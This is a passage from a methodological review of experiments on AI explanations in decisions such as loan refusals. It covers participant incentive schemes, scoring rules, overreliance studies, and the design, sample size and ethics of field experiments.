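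Similar failures occur in tasks unrelated to AI. Niederle and Vespa (2023), in *Cognitive Limitations*, describe an experiment in which a participant and two computers vote on the colour of a ball drawn from a jar with seven red balls and three blue ones. One computer always votes red, and the other votes for the true colour. The participant's vote matters only when the computers disagree, which happens only when the ball is blue, so she should vote blue. About 15 percent of participants do. When participants are told that their vote counts only if the computers disagree, 54 percent vote blue.

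Niederle and Vespa use the term "failure of contingent thinking" for cases where people choose well only after someone directs their attention to the relevant cases. Chan's participants fit this description, at least on average. A hint does not remove every difficulty, since 46 percent still voted wrongly in the other experiment.

### From bids to the worth of an explanation

A bid measures how much a person expects an explanation to be worth before seeing it. Chan's results suggest that this expected value can move in the opposite direction from the explanation's actual usefulness. Aina, Amelio and Bruett point to a related problem, that people consider information less informative while it is still hypothetical. A bank that asked its loan officers to bid for explanations might conclude that the explanations were worthless to the officers who know most about the applicants and could use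 them best.

People can also pay too much for an explanation. Investors in the lending game by Bauer and colleagues earned slightly less when they saw explanations, so paying for them would have added to the loss. To measure an explanation's effect on decisions, researchers should give it to some people at random and compare their earnings with those of people who don't get it. They could then compare the difference in earnings with what a third group bids for the explanation, to see how far people's expectations are from its actual value.

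People also bid out of curiosity, and Chan's design offers a way to measure how much. Some participants could buy the explanation before making their prediction, while others saw it only after their prediction was final, when it could no longer affect their bonus. If, for example, the first group bids 35 cents on average and the second bids 20, about 15 cents of the first group's bid reflects the hope of deciding better. Without the second group, a researcher could mistakenly attribute all 35 cents to that hope.

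Even a well-informed bid reflects only what the explanation is worth to the bidder. In Chan's first experiment, an explanation could reveal discrimination against a borrower, who would benefit if the loan officer saw it. The officer, however, might rather pay not to see it. If bids can't go below zero, this officer and an indifferent one will both bid zero. Researchers can distinguish them by allowing negative bids, which show how much people must be paid to look.

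Bids from decision subjects have a different weakness. They can be low even when the person wants an explanation. A woman who has just been refused a loan may have little money to spare, and she may bid nothing because she thinks the bank owes her a free explanation, as it may well under European law.

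## Rewards and stakes

Some of the experiments described so far paid everyone a flat fee, while others paid for correct answers or let participants keep what they earned in a game. These differences make results hard to compare, because payment can attract participants, keep them attentive through a long series of loan applications, and stand in for the consequences of a real decision. A generous flat fee attracts participants quickly but gives them no reason to read an explanation.

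### What researchers pay and what they report

*Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviews 97 papers from before December 2023 in which crowd workers made decisions with help from an AI system. In 52 of them, workers could earn a bonus, usually on top of base pay. Only 12 discuss how incentives may have affected the results, five discuss how participants learned about the payment scheme, and eight do not mention pay at all. Most of the papers give no reason for the amounts paid.

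If an explanation seems to have no effect and the study doesn't report how it paid participants, readers can't tell whether the explanation was useless or the participants had no reason to use it.

Kaur and colleagues propose a procedure for designing payments, the Incentive-Tuning Framework:

1. State what the payment is for, such as fair compensation, careful work or realistic stakes.
2. Set the base pay, taking into account the minimum wage, the difficulty of the task and the results of a pilot.
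3. Decide whether to offer a bonus and, if so, how large it should be, what it should reward and how performance translates into money.
4. Ask participants whether the pay seemed fair and motivated them.
5. Consider how the scheme may have affected the results.

Kaur and colleagues applied the framework to two published studies. One study, about planning trips with AI advice, had paid participants £8 an hour plus 20p for each correct answer. Kaur and colleagues considered adding a bonus for being right when the AI was wrong, which would discourage blind reliance. They decided against it because the study was meant to measure how far people relied on the AI, and the bonus would have paid them to behave in a particular way.

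The other study asked how much people valued a system's decisions about hate speech, so it had no correct answers to reward. They suggested a bonus for passing comprehension checks instead. Such a bonus would be a mistake in a study of whether people read explanations of their own accord.

The framework is a sensible checklist, but Kaur and colleagues applied it only in theory. Nobody has shown that studies designed with it produce better data.

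### What each scheme rewards

The examples in this table come from papers in the review.

| Scheme | Example | What it rewards | Distortion it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat pay | $2.50 for taking part | Finishing | Rushing, or accepting every prediction |
| Pay per correct answer | £0.50 each | Accuracy | Ignoring anything that doesn't affect accuracy, such as fairness |
| Threshold bonus | $5 for more than 65 percent correct | Reaching the target | Coasting when the target is safe, giving up when it is out of reach |
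| Penalty for errors | 5 cents for a correct prediction, minus 2 cents for a wrong one | Avoiding mistakes | Anxiety, or dropping out |
| One round paid at random | $1 if a randomly chosen prediction is correct | Treating every round as the one that counts | Carelessness, because each round probably won't count |

As in Chan's lending experiment, paying for accuracy can even make people less interested in an explanation that might reveal discrimination.

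The threshold for earning a bonus can determine how much people rely on the system. Suppose a loan officer in an experiment makes 20 decisions, and each of the system's predictions has an 80 percent chance of being right. If the bonus requires 13 correct decisions, she has a 97 percent chance of earning it by accepting every prediction, so she has little reason to read the explanations. If it requires 18, accepting everything gives her only a 21 percent chance, so she has a good reason to look for the system's mistakes. A researcher could find heavy overreliance with the lower threshold and much less with the higher one, even with the same explanations.

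A penalty for wrong decisions widens the difference in pay between being right and being wrong, from 5 cents to 7 in the table's example. If people dislike losing money more than they like gaining it, as prospect theory holds, a 2-cent penalty will motivate them more than 2 extra cents of reward. However, if participants may decline to decide, a penalty can make them decline more often, which researchers could mistake for distrust of the system.

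In games with many rounds, paying for one randomly chosen round gives participants reason to treat each decision as if it were the only one, because they don't know which round will count. When every round pays, gains and losses tend to average out, so a cautious investor may lend to someone she would turn down if that were her only loan. She may also take more risks once she has built up some earnings. The disadvantage of paying for one round is that a $1 prize in a 20-round game makes each decision worth 5 cents on average.

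### Paying for honest probabilities

A researcher may want to know how likely participants think a borrower is to repay, and whether an explanation changes that estimate. Participants should then earn the most by answering honestly, but a simple payment rule can fail to ensure this. Suppose a participant believes that the chance of repayment is 70 percent. She receives $1, minus one cent for each percentage point between her answer and the outcome, where repayment counts as 100 and default as 0. If she answers 70 percent, she earns an average of 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 30 = 58 cents, but if she exaggerates and answers 100 percent, she earns an average of 70 cents.

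A quadratic scoring rule, also called a Brier rule, removes this incentive by squaring the error:

payment in dollars = 1 − (outcome − r)²

Here r is the reported probability, and the outcome is 1 if the borrower repays and 0 if not. If the participant believes that the probability of repayment is p, she expects to earn:

1 − p(1 − r)² − (1 − p)r² = 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²

She can influence only the last term, which is zero when r equals p and reduces her earnings otherwise. She therefore does best to report exactly what she believes. The table shows her payments if p is 70 percent.

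| Reported probability | If the borrower repays | If the borrower defaults | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75 cents | 75 cents | 75 cents |
| 70% | 91 cents | 51 cents | 79 cents |
| 90% | 99 cents | 19 cents | 75 cents |
| 100% | 100 cents | 0 cents | 70 cents |

The derivation assumes that she is risk-neutral, meaning that she cares only about her average earnings. A cautious person will move her answer towards 50 percent, where the payment is certain. For example, if her satisfaction grows with the square root of her earnings, her best answer is about 65 percent. The incentive is also weak near her true belief, since an answer 10 points off costs her only one cent on average.

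The binarized scoring rule, which Hossain and Okui published in 2013, addresses participants' caution about risk by giving them a chance to win a fixed prize instead of a sum of money that varies with their score. A score of 0.91 gives a participant a 91 percent chance of winning. Because she can only win or lose, even a cautious participant should want the highest possible chance and report honestly.

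In practice, though, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) found that describing this rule's incentives in detail made people's answers less truthful, pulling them towards the middle of the scale. This can make an explanation's effect look smaller than it is. Suppose people believe the probability of repayment is 70 percent without an explanation and 85 percent with one, but everyone moves their answer a third of the way towards 50. The reported averages are then about 63 and 73 percent, so a 15-point effect looks like a 10-point one.

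Researchers can instead tell participants that an honest answer gives them the best chance of winning, and give the formula only to those who ask. In one study that Kaur and colleagues reviewed, the researchers explained the reward structure in a tutorial and tested participants on it. Passing such a test shows that participants know the rules, but not that the rules lead them to answer honestly.

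### When checking is worth the effort

Following a system's prediction takes no effort, while checking it does. A participant who accepts a wrong prediction may therefore have decided, quite reasonably, that checking wasn't worth the few cents at stake. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, express this as a rule. Someone who cares about her earnings and her effort will accept the system's answer if:

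P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β)

P_AI is the probability that the system is right, and P_H is the probability that the person deciding would be right if she worked out the answer herself. She gains γ for a correct decision and loses β for a wrong one. λ is the value she places on the effort of working out the answer.

Suppose a loan officer in an experiment would be right 75 percent of the time on her own, the system is right 65 percent of the time, and she would give up one cent to avoid the work. If a correct decision earns 6 cents and errors cost nothing, avoiding the work is worth 1/6 of a correct decision, or about 17 percentage points of accuracy. She accepts the system's prediction because its 65 percent accuracy is higher than her own 75 percent minus 17 points, which is 58 percent. If a correct decision earns 50 cents, avoiding the work is worth only 2 points, and she does the work because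 65 is less than 73.

An explanation can have the same effect as higher pay if it makes the work easier. If it reduces the effort from one cent to 0.3 cents, the term is 5 points even at the lower reward, and she no longer accepts the prediction blindly. Explanations should therefore have the most effect on whether people check when the reward is moderate, because people may not bother with even an easy check when the reward is tiny, and will check with or without help when it is large.

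*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this reasoning in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to, and a simulated AI suggested the right one 80 percent of the time. As an explanation, some participants saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

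The highlighted path reduced overreliance in mazes of 50 by 50 squares, but not in mazes of 10 by 10, which are easy to solve without help. Written directions such as "left, up, right" were no better than no explanation, presumably because they took so long to follow. When the path changed colour after crossing a wall, overreliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw this version.

In the fourth experiment, 114 people solved large mazes for a bonus of 1 cent per correct answer in one half of the study and 50 cents in the other. Half of them saw the highlighted path. Both the larger bonus and the explanation reduced overreliance, and the explanation had the larger effect. The estimates appear to be log-odds. If so, the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion were about 2.5 times higher with the small bonus and about 12 times higher without the explanation.

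However, the main analysis estimates the two effects separately, so it does not show whether the explanation helped more at one level of pay than at the other. Each participant also worked under both bonuses, and going from 50 cents to 1 cent may have discouraged people who would have worked hard for 1 cent if they had seen no other bonus.

The fifth experiment measured how much people valued the saved effort by letting them choose between more pay and an explanation. In medium-sized mazes, they gave up about 19 more credits (just under 2 cents) for a highlighted path than for written directions. This suggests that even a very small bonus can matter as much to people as avoiding the effort of thinking.

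Mazes are a favourable case because anyone who follows the path can see whether it crosses a wall. People usually can't tell from a feature-based explanation of a loan decision whether the prediction is correct.

### Pressure and the kind of explanation

*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) varied both pay and explanations in a task where checking is much harder. The 302 participants judged whether 24 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They made a first judgment, saw an AI's advice and then made a final judgment. About a third saw only the advice, a third also saw the words that had influenced it, and a third also saw a justification written by ChatGPT.

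Each participant judged eight reviews under each of three payment schemes. The first paid 50 cents for every correct answer. The second also deducted 80 cents for every error. The third paid the 50 cents only for correct answers given within 30 seconds.

The penalty's effect depended on the type of explanation. With highlighted words, participants who had first been wrong switched to correct advice more often under the penalty, and participants resisted wrong advice as well as they did without it. With written justifications, the penalty led participants to switch to correct advice about 5 percent less often and resist wrong advice about 8 percent less often. A researcher who tested only one payment scheme could therefore have drawn a different conclusion about which explanation works better.

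This is the most direct evidence that pay changes the effect of an explanation, but it is weak. In the regressions, the payment scheme did not significantly predict either measure of reliance, so the differences may be due to chance. The penalty was also milder than it looked, because Haduong and Smith guaranteed everyone at least $20 an hour.

The penalty made people more careful. They took 40 percent longer over their first judgment and 10 percent longer to consider the advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. Extra effort could not help much, because people can detect fake reviews like these only about 55 percent of the time, and Haduong and Smith had selected the reviews so that the AI was wrong on about half of them. The time limit mostly did harm. People rushed, using an average of 20 of their 30 seconds, and their accuracy fell.

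### When higher pay increases reliance

In the maze experiment, people who could earn more relied less on wrong suggestions. Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues found in *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (2024; published in *Management Science*, January 2026) that financial incentives made people rely more on an algorithm. Nearly 1,500 participants estimated the nightly prices of Airbnb apartments in Vienna for a fixed payment, for pay based on accuracy, or in a tournament. They received no advice, an algorithm's estimate, or an algorithm's estimate described as also incorporating the judgment of human experts.

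Researchers often measure reliance on numerical advice by how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the advice, as a share of the gap between the two. Someone who first estimates €60, sees advice of €100 and settles on €80 has given the advice a weight of 50 percent. Performance pay raised this weight by about 14 percentage points for the first apartment and about 9 points for later ones.

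The two results are compatible, because in both cases pay moved people towards the more accurate answer. The algorithm's prices were far more accurate than the participants' own, so people who wanted to earn more were right to rely on it, whereas the measure in the mazes counted only wrong suggestions. Researchers therefore need to know how good the advice was before they can interpret whether an incentive increased or reduced reliance.

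But having money at stake does not always make people use good advice more. An early abstract of *Incentives, Framing, and Trust in AI*, by Greiner and colleagues, cites experiments from 1986 and 1990 in which incentives led people to put effort into their own judgments instead of relying on a helpful algorithm. The abstract also reports that incentives improved performance. In the later analysis, people spent more time on the task, but most of the reductions in their final errors were not statistically significant.

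The effect of describing the algorithm differently also depended on how people were paid. For the first apartment, mentioning human experts raised the weight people gave the advice by about 9 points if they had fixed pay, but not at all if they had performance pay. The difference was smaller and no longer significant for later apartments. Mentioning experts did not explain any particular estimate, but the result matters for research on explanations because information that seems persuasive when nothing is at stake may matter less to people who earn more for being right.

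### Paying people to decide for themselves

Holstein and colleagues used their rule to design a bonus that offsets the effort of independent work. They asked 180 people to identify up to 30 distorted pictures in five minutes. For each picture, participants saw an AI's answer and how confident it was, and chose whether to accept the answer or classify the picture themselves. They saw no explanations. There were three groups of 60:

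- The baseline group earned 6p for every correct answer.
- The static bonus group earned 3p for every correct answer, plus 3p if they had classified the picture themselves.
- The dynamic bonus group earned 3p for every correct answer, plus 6p for classifying a picture themselves when the AI's confidence was low.

On pictures that people tend to classify better than the AI, the baseline group accepted the AI's answer 22 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for the static group and 13 percent for the dynamic group. But the bonuses also discouraged people from accepting good advice. On pictures where the AI was better, acceptance fell from 73 percent in the baseline group to 30 percent in the static group and 52 percent in the dynamic group.

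Some of this independence was only apparent. In the static group, participants chose to classify a picture themselves and then entered the AI's answer 45 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent in the baseline group. Some admitted doing this to collect the bonus. A researcher who measured reliance by how often people accepted the AI's answer would have counted these cases as independent decisions.

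Holstein and colleagues also report that the dynamic bonus significantly improved accuracy, from 64.3 to 65.3 percent, but this is doubtful. They give the improvement as 0.09 standard deviations. With two groups of 60, a difference that small would ordinarily produce a t statistic of about 0.09 × √30 ≈ 0.5, far below the usual threshold of about 2, yet they report 5.04. Their weighted tests seem to assume much more precision than 60 people per group can provide. By the same calculation, the overall drop in acceptance is large enough to be convincing, but the gain in accuracy could easily be chance.

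### A small bonus and a refused mortgage

A bonus of a dollar or two can show whether people are able to use an explanation when they have some reason to try, but it cannot reproduce what a mortgage means to an applicant. An applicant who loses the house she wanted also loses time, plans and perhaps some dignity, and these losses have no monetary equivalent. Researchers also cannot simply extrapolate from small stakes to large ones. The maze experiment measured behaviour between 1 cent and 50 cents, and behaviour could level off or change direction long before the stakes reach €200,000.

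Small bonuses are less unrealistic for the loan officer, because her decision depends on the personal consequences of a mistake rather than the value of the mortgage. If she earns a fixed salary, has 40 files to get through by evening and rarely learns which borrowers default, she may have little more reason to check a prediction than a crowd worker with a 6p bonus and a countdown. Holstein and colleagues similarly expect the problem to be serious in medical diagnosis and legal review, where caseloads are large and rewards may not reflect the value of independent judgment. An experiment with a very large bonus might make such professionals look more careful than they are at work.

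For both groups, the ranking of explanations is more likely to hold at higher stakes than the exact error rates are. If one explanation leads to fewer errors than another at 10 cents, $1 and $10 per decision, that is some reason to expect the same ranking at higher stakes. A ranking that changes between 10 cents and $1 is weak evidence about mortgage decisions. Researchers have to vary the stakes to find out whether a ranking holds, and few have done so.

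### Ways to raise the stakes

Researchers can afford larger stakes if they pay bonuses to only a few participants. With a budget of $1,000 for 500 participants, a researcher could offer everyone up to $2, or draw five people at random and offer each of them up to $200. The average cost is the same, but people may treat a 1 percent chance of $200 as if it were $2, or ignore it. Ethics committees may also worry that a large prize will lead people to accept risks or share data that they otherwise wouldn't. And because 495 people get no bonus, the base pay has to be fair by itself.

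Researchers can give participants more to consider than their own earnings by letting their decisions affect real third parties. Chan did this with $10,000 loans, and Bauer and colleagues did it by paying some of their borrowers. The ethical problem is that participants' mistakes can harm people outside the study. If untrained crowd workers follow a biased prediction, a real borrower may miss out on a loan. Researchers can limit the harm by obtaining the third parties' consent and ensuring that even the worst outcome leaves them no worse off than they would have been without the study.

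Professionals, such as the real estate experts in Bauer and colleagues' second study, bring habits from work where errors have consequences. But they are expensive to recruit, so samples tend to be small, and a bonus that motivates a crowd worker may not motivate them. A bank that tests its own loan officers must also assure them that their scores won't affect their careers, which removes some of the pressure that made them useful to study.

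Researchers can also create losses by giving participants money at the start and taking some of it away after each mistake. Ethically, nobody should leave with less than the pay they were promised, so participants can lose only what the researcher gave them. They may see this as the researcher's money and gamble with it more freely than with their own. The loss may feel more real if they earn the money first, as Chugunova and Luhan's participants earned some of their tokens, but this also makes the study longer and the loss more unpleasant. Kaur and colleagues warn that heavy penalties can put people off taking part, and those who remain may be unusually tolerant of risk.

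The evidence that higher stakes improve an experiment is mixed. In the studies of hotel reviews and apartment prices, incentives made people spend more time on their decisions but did little for their accuracy. In one experiment in Kaur and colleagues' review, the amount at stake had no effect on people's trust in a model, though the experiment tested only a limited range of stakes. Holstein and colleagues cite research on crowd work by Ho and colleagues, in which performance pay improved quality only in tasks where effort makes a difference. That fits the contrast between the mazes, where a careful person can always find the error, and the hotel reviews, where care hardly helps.

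Predicting whether a borrower will repay is probably more like judging the reviews. A researcher can test this in a pilot by offering two levels of pay and checking whether the higher one improves decisions or only slows them down. If it does not improve them, the money is better spent on more participants. With $2,000 and a base payment of $3, a researcher can recruit 500 people who each earn a $1 bonus, or 250 who each earn $5. The smaller sample makes every estimate about 40 percent less precise.

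## A/B tests and field experiments

A bank can test explanations on people whose applications it has refused. It sends them different explanations at random and records what they do next. In a field experiment like this, or an A/B test on an online service, participants face a real problem rather than stakes simulated with bonuses, and they often don't know that anyone is comparing explanations.

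### What to randomise

The bank can randomise individual applicants, so that each person it refuses has an equal chance of receiving letter A or letter B. This gives the most precise results for a given number of applicants. It works less well if staff explain refusals in person, because an employee who has learned a better explanation can't easily go back to a worse one for some customers. In that case, the bank can randomise branches, or switch between explanations from week to week in random order. But branches have different customers, and some weeks contain paydays or holidays, so the bank needs many branches or many weeks to even out these differences.

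Researchers should compare everyone the bank sent letter A with everyone it sent letter B, including people who never opened the envelope. Comparing only readers would undo the randomisation, because the two letters may attract different readers. However, including non-readers dilutes the effect. If a fifth of customers read an explanation and it makes them 5 percentage points less likely to appeal, the groups' appeal rates differ by only 1 point.

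### What appeals and other records mean

Behaviour in the field is as ambiguous as behaviour in a game.

| What the bank logs | Encouraging interpretation | Worrying interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer appeals | Applicants accept the refusal or see that it is correct | They have given up, or can't tell what to object to |
| Fewer complaints | They feel better treated | They think complaining is useless |
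| Fewer requests for a human decision (opt-outs) | They trust the system | They overlooked the option |
| More repeat applications | They know what to change | They are trying their luck |
| More corrected applications | They found errors in their data | They learned which answers the system rewards |

Looking at which appeals succeed helps to tell these interpretations apart. In this invented example, a bank sends each letter to 10,000 refused applicants.

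| Letter | Appeals | Successful appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Current letter | 500 | 100 |
| Letter A | 400 | 100 |
| Letter B | 400 | 60 |

Both new letters reduced appeals from 5 to 4 percent. Letter A seems to have deterred only people with no case, while letter B deterred about 40 people who would have won. These figures leave out applicants with good grounds who don't appeal whichever letter they get. To find them, the bank could have staff re-examine a random sample of refusals from each group, including uncontested ones.

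Atreja, Im and colleagues (2023) show in *AppealMod* how far appeals can fall without anyone becoming more accepting. They worked with the volunteer moderators of a picture-sharing Reddit forum with over 29 million users. Over four months in 2022, 880 people appealed against bans. Before the moderators saw their appeals, a random half had to fill in a form asking them to describe their behaviour, explain the rule they had broken and judge some sample comments. The moderators received all 438 appeals from the control group but only 131 of the 442 from the form group, because the other users abandoned the form. They granted 48 appeals from the control group and 42 from the form group.

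Atreja and colleagues conclude that the form mostly deterred insincere and abusive users. Users were more likely to finish the form if their first message resembled past successful appeals, which supports this conclusion. But the success rate was 11.0 percent without the form and 9.5 percent with it. These results are compatible with anything from a fall of 5.5 percentage points to a rise of 2.5, so the form could have prevented up to half of the deserving users from winning their appeals.

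In a pilot, 11 of the 34 users who completed the form said they didn't know why the moderators had banned them, even though the ban message gave the reason. Similarly, a bank's records show that it sent an explanation, but not that the applicant understood it.

### More explanation, less trust

In an online course, students graded one another's essays, and an algorithm adjusted the grades for harsh, generous and careless graders. The grades counted towards a certificate. Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, randomly varied what 103 students read alongside their grade:

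- With low transparency, they read only that this was the grade they had received from their peers.
- With medium transparency, they read that a statistical procedure had corrected the grade for the graders' bias and accuracy.
- With high transparency, they also saw the individual grades from their peers and how the algorithm had adjusted them.

On the same page, students rated how well they understood the grading, how fair and accurate it was, and how much they trusted their peers to grade fairly. Kizilcec averaged the answers into a trust score from 0 to 6. The students had already graded their own essays, so Kizilcec could identify those whose grade was more than two points lower than they thought they deserved.

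| Transparency | Trust, grade lower than expected | Trust, grade about as expected |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Medium | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| High | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Among disappointed students, trust was higher when they saw an explanation of the procedure, but lowest when they also saw the individual grades. Transparency had no significant effect across all students, so a researcher who ignored students' expectations would have concluded that it didn't matter.

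Kizilcec suggests that the extra detail confused students or drew their attention back to the disappointing result. The wording may also have mattered, because the medium version presented the algorithm as a remedy for bias, which is reassuring as well as informative. A student who sees that the grades her classmates gave her varied widely may also have good reason to trust those grades less, and then the fall in trust would not mean that the explanation failed.

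The evidence is thin because the published statistics imply that only about 15 to 20 disappointed students were in each of the low and high groups. With so few people, the rise of 0.70 points from low to medium could easily be chance. The drop of 0.95 from medium to high is somewhat more convincing, but Kizilcec doesn't report a direct test of either difference. The stakes were real, but the outcome was measured by questionnaire, so the study can't show whether distrustful students contested their grades or left the course.

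### Why am I seeing this advertisement?

In *Why Am I Seeing This Ad?*, Kim, Barasz and John (2019) measured behaviour by working with a company that runs websites where members of loyalty programmes spend their points. The experiments changed only the title of a sidebar that recommended products.

On one site, with 9,079 users, the title of the product recommendations was either "Recommended" or "Recommended based on your clicks on our site". The longer title raised the click rate from 9 to 10 percent, and people spent more time and money on the recommended products. On another site, with 1,862 users, the longer title was "Recommended based on what you've shared with us". It raised the click rate from 8 to 12 percent, but revenue did not change significantly.

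The evidence for an effect on spending is weaker than the evidence for an effect on clicks. On the larger site, the analysis covers about 279,000 observations, or around 31 per user, and the published standard errors are roughly what they would be if every observation came from a different person. The effect on clicks would remain statistically significant after a large correction for repeated observations of the same users, but the effect on spending (p = 0.04) probably wouldn't. There was also no placebo title, such as "Recommended for you today", so users may have responded to the longer titles simply because they were more noticeable.

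Kim and colleagues are better known for showing that transparency can backfire, but that evidence comes from online studies with paid participants. In one, people's interest in an advertisement averaged 3.87 without a message, 3.56 when a message said the advertisement was based on their activity on the same site, and 2.83 when it said the advertisement was based on their activity on other websites. In another, with 348 people, interest was 2.96 out of 7 without a message, 3.10 when the advertisement relied on information they had provided, and 2.52 when the advertiser had inferred something about them.

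The field experiments disclosed only practices that most people find acceptable, so they can't show whether disclosing unacceptable ones also backfires on a real website. In the online studies, disclosing acceptable practices worked no better than disclosing nothing. Kim and colleagues think disclosure helped in the field because members trust loyalty programmes, but the experiments did not vary trust.

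### Work that an algorithm appears to assign

Bai, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity*, ran a 15-day experiment in a warehouse of the Chinese retailer Alibaba. A person gave half the workers their lists of products to collect, and a machine gave the other half theirs. Workers in the machine group rated the assignment process about one standard deviation fairer and worked 16 to 18 percent more efficiently. A second experiment with other workers had similar results.

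The experiment varied who seemed to be in charge and did not test explanations. The same rule assigned the lists in both groups, and nobody told the workers why they had received a particular list. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap*, workers in one group scanned a barcode, while a manager handed the others their lists, so the groups also differed in how much contact they had with a boss. The nearly 4,500 lists in the main experiment don't make up for its small sample of 50 workers.

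This result is the opposite of the German vignettes, in which people rated officials' decisions as fairer than a computer's. But collecting products is routine work, and the workers had lost nothing comparable to a daycare place. The finding may not extend to other workplaces either. In *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) randomly gave analysts at Peru's environmental enforcement agency lists of cases compiled by either managers or an algorithm. The algorithm's lists lowered the share of cases completed on time by 5 percentage points. However, the assignments themselves differed, and managers could use their discretion in matching cases to analysts, so the decline need not reflect any dislike of algorithms.

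To separate the effect of a system from the effect of what people are told about it, researchers have to vary the two independently. *Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* does this for performance feedback at work. It reports that AI feedback made employees more productive because it was better, but that telling them it came from AI made them less productive.

### How few tests concern consequential decisions

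There seem to be no published field experiments from 2024 to 2026 that randomise the explanation people receive for a refused loan, a rejected job application or a denied benefit.

Experiments on real decisions usually vary whether staff see a prediction at all. *Better Together?* (2025), for example, randomised whether child protection workers had access to an algorithm's score. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 trials that compare decisions made with and without an algorithm's help. Only 68 took place in real settings, and more than half of the 274 were in medicine. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) describes field experiments on automated decision systems as "still a nascent effort".

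The large tests of explanations are about entertainment and shopping. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) reports a five-week test with tens of millions of members of a video service, some of whom saw explanations with their recommendations. Explanations increased the viewing of unfamiliar titles by 0.2 percent and the number of sessions in which people found something to play by 0.3 percent. These are relative changes, so if 60 percent of sessions had led to a play without explanations, 60.18 percent would with them. The company considers such gains worthwhile at its scale, but they don't show whether anyone understood the recommendations.

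*Enabling Explainable Recommendation in E-commerce with LLM-powered Product Knowledge Graph* (2024) reports a 5.19 percent rise in clicks, but the explanations were introduced together with a new way of choosing the products, so either could have caused the rise.

Content moderation decisions can do more harm, since people can lose their posts or accounts, but these experiments also tend to vary something other than the explanation. *In Suspense About Suspensions?* (Gleason, Leavitt and Daly, 2025) varied how long suspensions lasted and found that longer ones worked better for first-time offenders.

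### How many refusals a test needs

Appeals are rare, which makes them expensive to study. To compare two percentages, p₁ and p₂, the formula from the section on vignettes becomes:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a fall in the appeal rate from 5 to 4 percent requires n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0384) / 0.01² ≈ 6,735 people per group, or almost 13,500 in total. A bank that refuses 500 applicants a month would need more than two years to reach that total. By contrast, 350 participants were enough to detect a moderate difference in ratings.

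Randomising branches requires an even larger sample, because applicants at the same branch tend to behave alike. If each branch contributes m people and their behaviour has correlation ρ, the sample has to grow by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 500 refused applicants per branch and a correlation of 0.01, the factor is about 6, so the bank needs roughly 81,000 applicants at 160 branches. Common outcomes, such as whether applicants log in to read the explanation, require fewer people but are less informative.

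### Spillovers and novelty

Randomisation assumes that one person's explanation doesn't affect another's behaviour, but in practice people talk to each other. Kizilcec's study grew out of a university class in which students discovered that classmates with a different teaching assistant had received better grades. If refused applicants post their letters in an online forum, people with the uninformative letter can learn from the informative one, which shrinks the measured effect. They may also become angry that others got a better answer, which would exaggerate the effect. *Balancing Acts*, a study of removed social media posts, examines whether users learn from seeing others punished as well as from their own punishment. Randomising whole branches or regions reduces contact between people who receive different explanations, but it requires a larger sample.

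Loan officers can carry what they learn from one application to the next. Wang and Baiocchi define four effects that capture this for algorithmic advice, which can also apply to explanations. Suppose officers are right 75 percent of the time before they get explanations, 79 percent when they first see them, 77 percent after months of use, and 72 percent after the bank takes the explanations away.

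| Effect | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | First use against never | 79 − 75 = +4 |
| Habituation | Long use against first use | 77 − 79 = −2 |
| Global | Long use against never | 77 − 75 = +2 |
| Skilling | After removal against never | 72 − 75 = −3 |

If a bank randomly hid explanations from experienced officers on some applications, it would compare about 77 percent with 72 percent and find a gain of 5 points, but introducing explanations everywhere would gain only 2. Wang and Baiocchi recommend giving some people help throughout, giving others none, and having the rest start or stop at different times. Only 51 of the 274 trials in their review examined how effects change with repeated use or persist after the help ends.

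Staggered starts also let researchers detect novelty effects by comparing newcomers with experienced users in the same week. Bai and colleagues found that their results persisted beyond workers' first day, which rules out a novelty effect limited to that day. But 15 days is too short to tell whether workers would still be faster after a year.

### What companies choose to publish

Companies own the records, decide what researchers may vary and can withhold unwelcome results. In the loyalty programme experiments, the company collected the data.

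Companies may disclose little about their experiments. Roblox's *Rethinking Chat for Fun, Gameplay, and Civility* (2026) reports that notices and time-outs in the gaming platform's text chat led to 5 percent fewer filtered messages and 6 percent fewer penalties resulting from abuse reports. It doesn't give the number of users, the length of the test or the uncertainty of the estimates. Because time-outs stop people from typing, the reductions don't show that the notices taught them anything.

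Some disappointing results do get published. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two trials on the neighbourhood network Nextdoor, each with 100,000 users, in which making offensive content less visible had no significant effect on visits or on what people posted. But nobody knows how many other trials remain unpublished. Researchers can protect themselves by registering in advance the outcomes they will measure and securing a written right to publish whatever they find.

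### Explanations that people are owed

Withholding explanations from a control group is harmless when a system recommends films, but unethical when a bank refuses loans, and illegal where the law entitles applicants to an explanation. An applicant in that group might miss an error in her data or the deadline for an appeal. For similar reasons, *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019) used comparisons in existing data instead of removing comments at random, although such comparisons provide weaker evidence of cause and effect.

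The bank can instead compare two adequate explanations. Each letter gives the actual reasons for the refusal and says how to appeal, but one adds a counterfactual and the other a ranking of the inputs. Nobody should know beforehand which is better.

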